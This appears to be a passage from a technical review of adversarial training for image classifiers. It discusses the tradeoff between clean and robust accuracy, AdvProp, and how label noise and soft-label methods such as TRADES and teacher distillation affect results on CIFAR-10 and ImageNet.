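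Even a learner that knew the distribution perfectly would have to choose between high accuracy and robustness, so the argument does not depend on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a classifier with both properties seems to conflict with human vision. They answer that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that networks may rely on such features even where a better classifier exists. Other toy models lead to the opposite result. In Li and Li's model, for example, adversarial training does not reduce clean accuracy. Which of these models is closer to real photographs is an empirical question.

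In their survey of the dispute, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that one group of replies attributes the loss of clean accuracy to a shortage of training data. The two WideResNet-70-16 entries in the table, which come from the same project, support this. Extra data raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. The equivalent pair on CIFAR-100 improved by 8.3 and 6.9 points. If the perturbation budget alone determined the loss, more data should not have recovered so much clean accuracy.

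In apparent contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they trained on small subsets of the data, particularly with handwritten digits. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. The two findings are compatible if standard training makes good use of a moderate amount of data while robust training needs far more. Tsipras and colleagues used at most the full datasets, so they did not test the larger amounts of data used in the experiments with millions of extra images.

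The best robust network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 94.8% for the standard network, but the standard network is much smaller and was trained without extra images. RobustBench doesn't list a standard network with the same size and data as the robust one. Such a network would probably score higher, so robustness probably reduces clean accuracy by more than this gap suggests.

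The combined system in the last row has higher clean accuracy than the standard network and still resists attacks on 69.7% of images. It isn't a matched comparison either, because it pairs a robust network with a second one and also had extra data. Its results don't contradict the theorem, since both accuracies would be possible if CIFAR-10 followed the toy distribution and the strong feature was right about 94% of the time.

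### A fault in the training method

Zhou and Pei propose that adversarial training also misses useful features that could become robust. They use an example with two features per class, such as a car's wheels and headlights. Both features are visible in 60% of images, and each is visible alone in 20%. A network tends to learn one feature before the other. Under standard training, learning the second always helps, because the network can then recognise images in which the first is missing.

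Learning a second feature may not help under attack, because the new feature is still easy to manipulate and using it gives the attacker another way to change the answer. With the values Zhou and Pei choose, learning the second feature raises the probability of the right answer from 0 to 0.20 on the fifth of images that show only that feature. But on images with both features, which are three times as common, the probability drops from 0.52 to 0.21. The average loss therefore rises, so training doesn't push the model to learn the feature.

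The calculation depends on values chosen by hand, including how badly the attacker can exploit each feature. It shows how training could get stuck but doesn't measure how often this happens in real networks. Their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 is more direct evidence that the method matters. Ordinary adversarial training gave 83.9% clean accuracy and 43.8% under AutoAttack. Generalist, which separates learning for clean accuracy from learning for robustness, gave 88.1% and 46.0%. If 83.9% had been the highest clean accuracy possible at that level of robustness, no method could have improved both figures with the same data and budget. Zhou and Pei's own method uses softened labels.

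These results make it likely that limited data and imperfect training cause much of the loss seen in practice, but they don't show that either causes all of it. A convincing test would train standard and robust networks of equal size on increasingly large datasets, up to hundreds of millions of images, and check whether the gap closes.

### AdvProp: natural labels for better clean accuracy

Adversarial examples with natural labels can also help when robustness isn't the goal. Xie and colleagues developed AdvProp to improve accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by using adversarial images as additional training data.

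Earlier attempts to mix clean and adversarial images had usually lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues blame batch normalization, a common component that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and standard deviation over the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and deviations, so statistics from a mixed batch suit neither kind. AdvProp keeps two sets:

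1. Attack a clean batch, with the auxiliary set of statistics in the network.
2. Run the clean batch through the network with the main set, and the adversarial batch with the auxiliary set.
3. Add the two losses, both for the natural labels, and update the shared weights.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary set and use only the main one.

The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The middle column gives results for training on the same kind of mixture without separate statistics. EfficientNets are a family of convolutional networks, with higher numbers for larger networks.

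| Network | Standard | Mixed, shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| EfficientNet-B8 | 84.8% | not reported | 85.5% |

With separate statistics, adversarial training raised the accuracy of ResNets instead of lowering it. The separate statistics mattered less for EfficientNet-B7 on clean ImageNet. It reached 85.1% without them, so they account for only 0.1 of its 0.7-point improvement. Xie and colleagues suggest that large EfficientNets can represent clean and adversarial images together, and that it also helped to limit perturbations to 4 brightness steps, where earlier studies had used 16. The separate statistics made more difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, where B7 scored 37.7% with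 standard training, 40.4% with shared statistics and 44.7% with separate statistics (AdvProp).

The strength of the attack also needs tuning. For the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, a budget of 4 gave 77.1% accuracy, below the 77.3% from standard training, while a budget of 1 gave 77.6%. Xie and colleagues report the best of four settings for each EfficientNet from B0 to B7, which may exaggerate the smallest gains, although every setting improved B7. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which tries to reduce the method's heavy computation, repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and found a gain of 0.8 points instead of 0.4.

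Kurakin and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. This would help a network that otherwise overfits and hurt one that already struggles to fit the data. The EfficientNet results agree with this, since AdvProp added at most 0.4 points to networks smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 to those larger than B4.

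AdvProp doesn't settle the dispute about robustness and accuracy. Xie and colleagues tested it on clean, distorted and unusually difficult images, but not under attack, and the finished network uses statistics from clean images only. They showed that learning from adversarial examples with natural labels can improve accuracy on clean images, but Tsipras and colleagues' argument is about whether a single classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

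## Changing the label during adversarial training

Adversarial training assumes that an image's natural label stays correct under any perturbation within the attacker's budget. This seems safe for most images, but some perturbed photographs of horses no longer look like horses, and training a network to label them "horse" may do harm. Researchers have tried replacing the label, softening it and restricting the attack. Several of these changes raise robust accuracy by a few points, but it is harder to show that the gains come from labels that fit the images better.

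### When the natural label stops fitting

Suppose a network classifies every image within the perturbation budget around a horse photograph as "horse". This counts as a success on a robustness benchmark. But if one of those images looks like a dog to people, the network's label should have changed. Researchers call this fault excessive invariance.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found perturbations of handwritten digits that stay within the budget but change the digit people see. Defending a network against ordinary adversarial examples made it less accurate on these images. Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) cite this work in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* and examine CIFAR-10 images perturbed against an adversarially trained network. At 32/255, the class had plainly changed, with a ship turning into an airplane. At 16/255, many images were ambiguous. At 8/255, the usual training budget,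 the images they inspected kept their class, though some showed traces of another.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence on how often this happens. The researchers ran AutoAttack at 8/255 against the WideResNet-94-16 that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, and the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then classified those attacked images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

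The attack targeted the network, not people, so this doesn't measure how robust people are. The same people also made mistakes when classifying the clean versions, so the attack didn't cause all the errors. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which suggests that the attack accounts for around six points of the 9.5-point shortfall.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs, and the curves level off near 90% robust accuracy even with unlimited perfect training data. They note that this agrees with the human figure, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because the human figure rests on a rough assumption and the curves extend to about a billion times the computation used for their best network.

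They call an image invalid if fewer than two of the four observers gave the natural label and no person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the adversarial label was the better description for fewer than 3% of test images. Most of the other invalid images had no clear class, so neither label suited them.

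These images came from a strong attack on an exceptionally robust network, and perturbations made against less robust networks are harder to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example from training, an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after a ten-step PGD attack. So the problem can occur during training, but nobody has counted how often.

### Label mismatch as label noise

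Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that a perturbation does harm even if it only makes an image more ambiguous. They treat the correct label as a set of probabilities, which we can think of as the answers of many people. Suppose that 70% of people still see a horse after the attack and 30% see a dog. Training labels every such image "horse", so about 30% of the labels differ from what a randomly chosen person would have answered. Averaged over the perturbed images, the share of wrong labels is at least about

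$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\tfrac12\sum_k \big|P_{\text{assigned}}(k\mid x') - P_{\text{true}}(k\mid x')\big|\right]$$

minus a small correction that shrinks as the dataset grows. The expression in brackets is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities.

They also prove that a one-step attack on an ideal classifier creates noise of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

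with the same correction. Here $q$ is the average probability of the assigned label on clean images, $L$ limits how fast that probability changes with the pixels, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are bounds on its curvature. For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images. But if the clean images are completely unambiguous, $q = 1$ and the bound is no longer positive. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are fairly clear, so the theorem guarantees little about them.

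Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, it fell from 47.4% to 41.4%. They argue that the network eventually memorises images whose labels contradict what it has learned from the other images.

Fitting wrong labels seems to damage robustness more than accuracy on clean images. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports experiments with standard training on simplified digit tasks where some labels were random. As the share of random labels grew, the error rate under attack jumped, while the rate on clean images rose much more slowly. Training on Nakkiran's black and white images, with 10% of the labels wrong, gave a similar result.

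Several observations fit the explanation. Robust overfitting disappears when Dong and colleagues train with a small enough perturbation budget, and it weakens when they train only on the images that a group of other networks classifies most confidently. In a fairly large network, robust error rises and then falls again after about 1,000 epochs. Researchers had already seen this second fall in standard training, where it often occurs only when many labels are wrong.

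Dong and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the labels in another experiment. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, against an adversarially trained network, kept the natural labels and trained a new network on them in the standard way. The new network clearly overfitted with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even when it was much larger.

However, the overfitting might come from visible ambiguity, from fragile features planted by the attack, or from both. Fowl and colleagues found that a fixed set of adversarial examples with natural labels can mislead a network through fragile features; Gaussian noise contains no such features. Attacking a robust network plants fewer of them, but the budget here was twice the largest that Fowl and colleagues used.

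### What each method trains towards

The proposed remedies are easiest to compare on one image. Suppose the classes are horse, dog and deer, and $x$ is a photograph of a horse. Let $x'$ be its attacked version, $y = (1, 0, 0)$ the natural label and $f$ the network in training. Ordinary adversarial training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y)$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to "horse".

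**The network's own output on the clean image.** TRADES applies the natural label only to the clean photograph, and trains the network to give the attacked version the same probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. If the network gives the clean photograph probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), those are the target for $x'$, and if it gives $x'$ (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), the divergence is 0.34. The attacker looks for the $x'$ that makes the divergence largest. The weight $\beta$ is usually about 6. A related method, MART, keeps the natural label on $x'$ and adds a similar term that gives more weight to images the network is unsure about.

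**A robust teacher's output on the attacked image.** Dong and colleagues first train a network $h$ by ordinary adversarial training. They then train a new network with the target

$$\lambda\,h^{T}(x') + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

The temperature $T$ divides the teacher's class scores before they become probabilities, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Tuning on a validation set gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ for CIFAR-10. With these values, if the teacher gives $x'$ the probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the temperature changes them to (0.52, 0.33, 0.15), and mixing in the natural label, here the first class, gives (0.62, 0.26, 0.12).

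**A standard teacher's output on the clean image.** Zhou and Pei use a network $g$ that has had only standard training. The new network starts from this teacher's weights and minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g^{\tau}(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 5. Even if the teacher is almost certain, with (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the softened target is (0.56, 0.24, 0.20).

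**Helper examples.** Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) thought that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary too far away in some directions. As Zhou and Pei describe the method, it adds a third image $x''$ with double the perturbation, and a standard network supplies its label $k$, the most probable class other than the natural one. The loss has the form

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x''), k)$$

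where $\gamma$ is another weight. In the example, the target for $x'$ is the same as in TRADES, while $x''$ gets the label "dog", or (0, 1, 0).

**The natural label with a gentler attack.** Lee and colleagues train on the natural label but give the attacker a softened one, which puts $1-\alpha$ on the natural class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the attacker raises the loss for the label (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and the network trains on the resulting image with the label (1, 0, 0). They aim to stop the attack from removing the horse's features or adding a dog's.

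The next table gives the total variation distance between each of the four targets for $x'$ and each of two possible sets of human answers. A smaller distance means a more accurate label.

| Target for the attacked image | Horse, dog, deer | Distance if 30% of people see a dog | Distance if everyone sees a horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural label | 1, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Own output on the clean image | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
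| Robust teacher and natural label | 0.62, 0.26, 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Softened standard teacher | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

All three soft targets are better than the natural label if the attack has made the horse ambiguous, and worse if it hasn't. A good labelling rule would have to tell these cases apart. A robust teacher could do so to some extent, because it classifies the attacked image and may be more confident when the horse is still clear. The other two soft targets depend only on the clean photograph, so they can't correct a mismatch that the attack creates, though they may still help training.

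### Results under AutoAttack

Dong and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a pre-activation ResNet-18, a slight variant of the usual design. The "best" columns show results from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest.

| Training | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural label | 82.7% | 47.4% | 41.4% |
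| Robust teacher, fixed settings ($T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$) | 82.9% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Robust teacher, fitted settings | 84.3% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 82.8% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| TRADES, robust teacher, fitted settings | 82.4% | 48.8% | 48.4% |

Soft labels with fitted settings almost eliminated robust overfitting. At the end of training, they gave over seven points more robust accuracy than ordinary training. But early stopping also avoids most of the loss from overfitting, and the gain over the best checkpoint of ordinary training was 1.7 points. Adding soft labels to TRADES gained only about a quarter of a point.

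Zhou and Pei compared a wider range of methods in April 2025. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, also under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Natural label | 83.9% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 48.7% |
| Helper examples | 82.5% | 50.1% |
| Softened standard teacher, $\beta=0$ | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| Softened standard teacher, $\beta=6$ | 83.5% | 51.9% |

With $\beta = 0$, the network trains only on the softened teacher's output. It beat TRADES by 4.1 points on clean images and 1.3 points under attack, the clearest improvement in both accuracies from any of the label changes. The gain over the natural label is even larger, but TRADES is the safer comparison because the natural-label baseline is low. Dong and colleagues got 47.4% from ordinary adversarial training of a similar network before it began to overfit, and Zhou and Pei may have measured their baseline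 after it had lost some robustness.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the natural label and changes the perturbation instead. It singles out "boundary" images, which the network classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Weakening or removing the perturbations on these images hardly changed the network's robust accuracy, and the right amount of perturbation improved its clean accuracy. Weakening or removing them on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

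Their method therefore trains on boundary images with only a tenth of the budget. It also adds a consistency term. The training program makes two augmented copies of a photograph (by flipping or cropping it, for example), attacks both and blends the results. The target for the blend is the same mixture of the network's outputs on the two clean copies:

$$f\big(\mu x_1' + (1-\mu)x_2'\big) \approx \mu f(x_1) + (1-\mu) f(x_2)$$

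So this part of the loss uses a soft target from clean images, much as TRADES does, although Wang and colleagues don't present it as a change of label. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Cons-AT, an earlier method, keeps the natural label and also requires similar outputs for two attacked copies of the same image.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
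|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural label | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

Robust Alignment improved on ordinary training by about a point of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, it beat Cons-AT by 0.3 points on clean images and 0.2 under attack, about as much as results varied between runs. When Wang and colleagues added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe, clean accuracy on a pre-activation ResNet-18 rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%.

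The finding about boundary images would make sense if a full-strength attack often changed the class people see in them, because the natural label would then teach the network little. But an image can be close to the network's boundary and still look clearly like a horse, and Wang and colleagues did not ask people what the perturbed images showed.

### Gains that don't need a better label

In Zhou and Pei's experiments, a teacher's labels helped only when they were softened. Robust accuracy was measured against PGD, without AutoAttack. Without the teacher's labels, their method reached 82.2% clean and 55.3% robust accuracy. Adding the labels at a temperature of 1, which leaves the teacher's output unchanged, lowered these figures to 81.6% and 53.4%. A temperature of 5 gave 83.5% and 56.8%. If soft labels helped because they were more accurate, the unsoftened output of a good teacher should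 have helped too. Softening makes the labels less confident for every image, whether or not the attack has made it ambiguous.

Network size also mattered. Zhou and Pei tried five existing methods with a standard teacher. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, all five lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD and raised that of a larger WideResNet-34-10. Zhou and Pei conclude that the teacher's answers are correct but too hard for a small network to learn. That may be right, but then the accuracy of the labels is not enough to predict whether they will help.

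Averaging a network's weights over the course of training, a common technique that smooths out late fluctuations, can give some of the same gains with natural labels. In results collected by Wang and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training with averaged weights reaches 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy on a pre-activation ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues got slightly lower robust accuracy, 49.1%, from fitted soft labels. Adding soft labels to averaging gave 84.1% clean and 49.8% robust accuracy, so the labels added a little clean accuracy and no robustness.

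House numbers are a partial exception. Dong and colleagues combined averaged weights, a robust teacher and a standard teacher, and compared fixed with fitted settings for the robust teacher. Fitting raised robust accuracy from 47.9% to 50.6%. Both networks had the same extra models, so the difference must come from the targets. However, the fitting procedure favors settings that give the validation labels high probability. Unless somebody relabels the perturbed validation images by eye, those are natural labels too, so the procedure can't detect images that no longer look like their original class. It finds a good overall level of confidence, which is useful, but it doesn't correct the labels of particular images. Training the teacher first also adds considerable computation.

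The obvious alternative explanation for the results of Lee and colleagues' method is that it weakens the attack. An attacker who raises the cross-entropy loss for a target $t$ changes the score of class $k$ roughly in proportion to $p_k - t_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's current probability for that class. In the example, $p$ is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the softened target is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The difference is (+0.10, 0, −0.10), so the attack begins by increasing the network's confidence that the image shows a horse. This happens whenever the network's confidence in the natural class exceeds $1-\alpha$.

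Their own measurements agree with this calculation. Against a standard network, which tends to be very confident, the attack with $\alpha = 0.01$ left accuracy at 80.0%, compared with 25.3% when $\alpha$ was 0.00001. A network they trained with $\alpha = 1$ had 32.4% clean accuracy and no robustness.

Lee and colleagues also found that the best $\alpha$ grew with the training budget, from 0 at 4/255 to 0.2 at 8/255 and 0.4 at 16/255. They attribute this to larger budgets changing the meaning of more images. But they tested every network at 8/255. A network trained at 16/255 faces stronger attacks during training than during testing, so a gentler training attack could help it even if no image changed class.

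They did not use AutoAttack, and their measured gains depend on which attack is used. On a WideResNet-34-10, adding the gentler attack to TRADES raised accuracy from 57.3% to 58.2% under PGD and from 54.4% to 55.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.6%. Adding it to MART raised accuracy by 1.1 points under PGD but lowered it by 1.7 points under Carlini–Wagner. The two attacks use different loss functions, and a real gain in robustness should not reverse between them.

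Testing the label-noise account directly would require people to label a sample of images perturbed during training. Researchers could then train one network on those labels and another on labels that are equally soft on average but don't depend on what each image looks like. If the first network did no better, softness alone would explain the gain.

### An adversarial label beyond the budget

Of the remedies here, only helper examples train on the adversarial label. When a horse image is perturbed towards "dog", the network learns to output "horse" up to the edge of the budget and "dog" at twice that distance. It must therefore still resist attacks within the budget, whereas labelling those attacks "dog" would train it to give the answer the attack aims for.

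In the comparison by Zhou and Pei, helper examples gave 1.4 points higher robust accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they raised clean accuracy from 55.2% to 59.2% and lowered robust accuracy from 23.9% to 23.4%. These results fit the idea that ordinary adversarial training makes a network keep predicting the natural label for too long.

It doesn't show that "dog" is the correct label for the doubly perturbed horse. With a budget of 8/255, the helper example can be up to 16/255 from the original image, a distance at which Lee and colleagues found many images ambiguous. A person might well call such an image half horse and half dog, but the method would still label it "dog".
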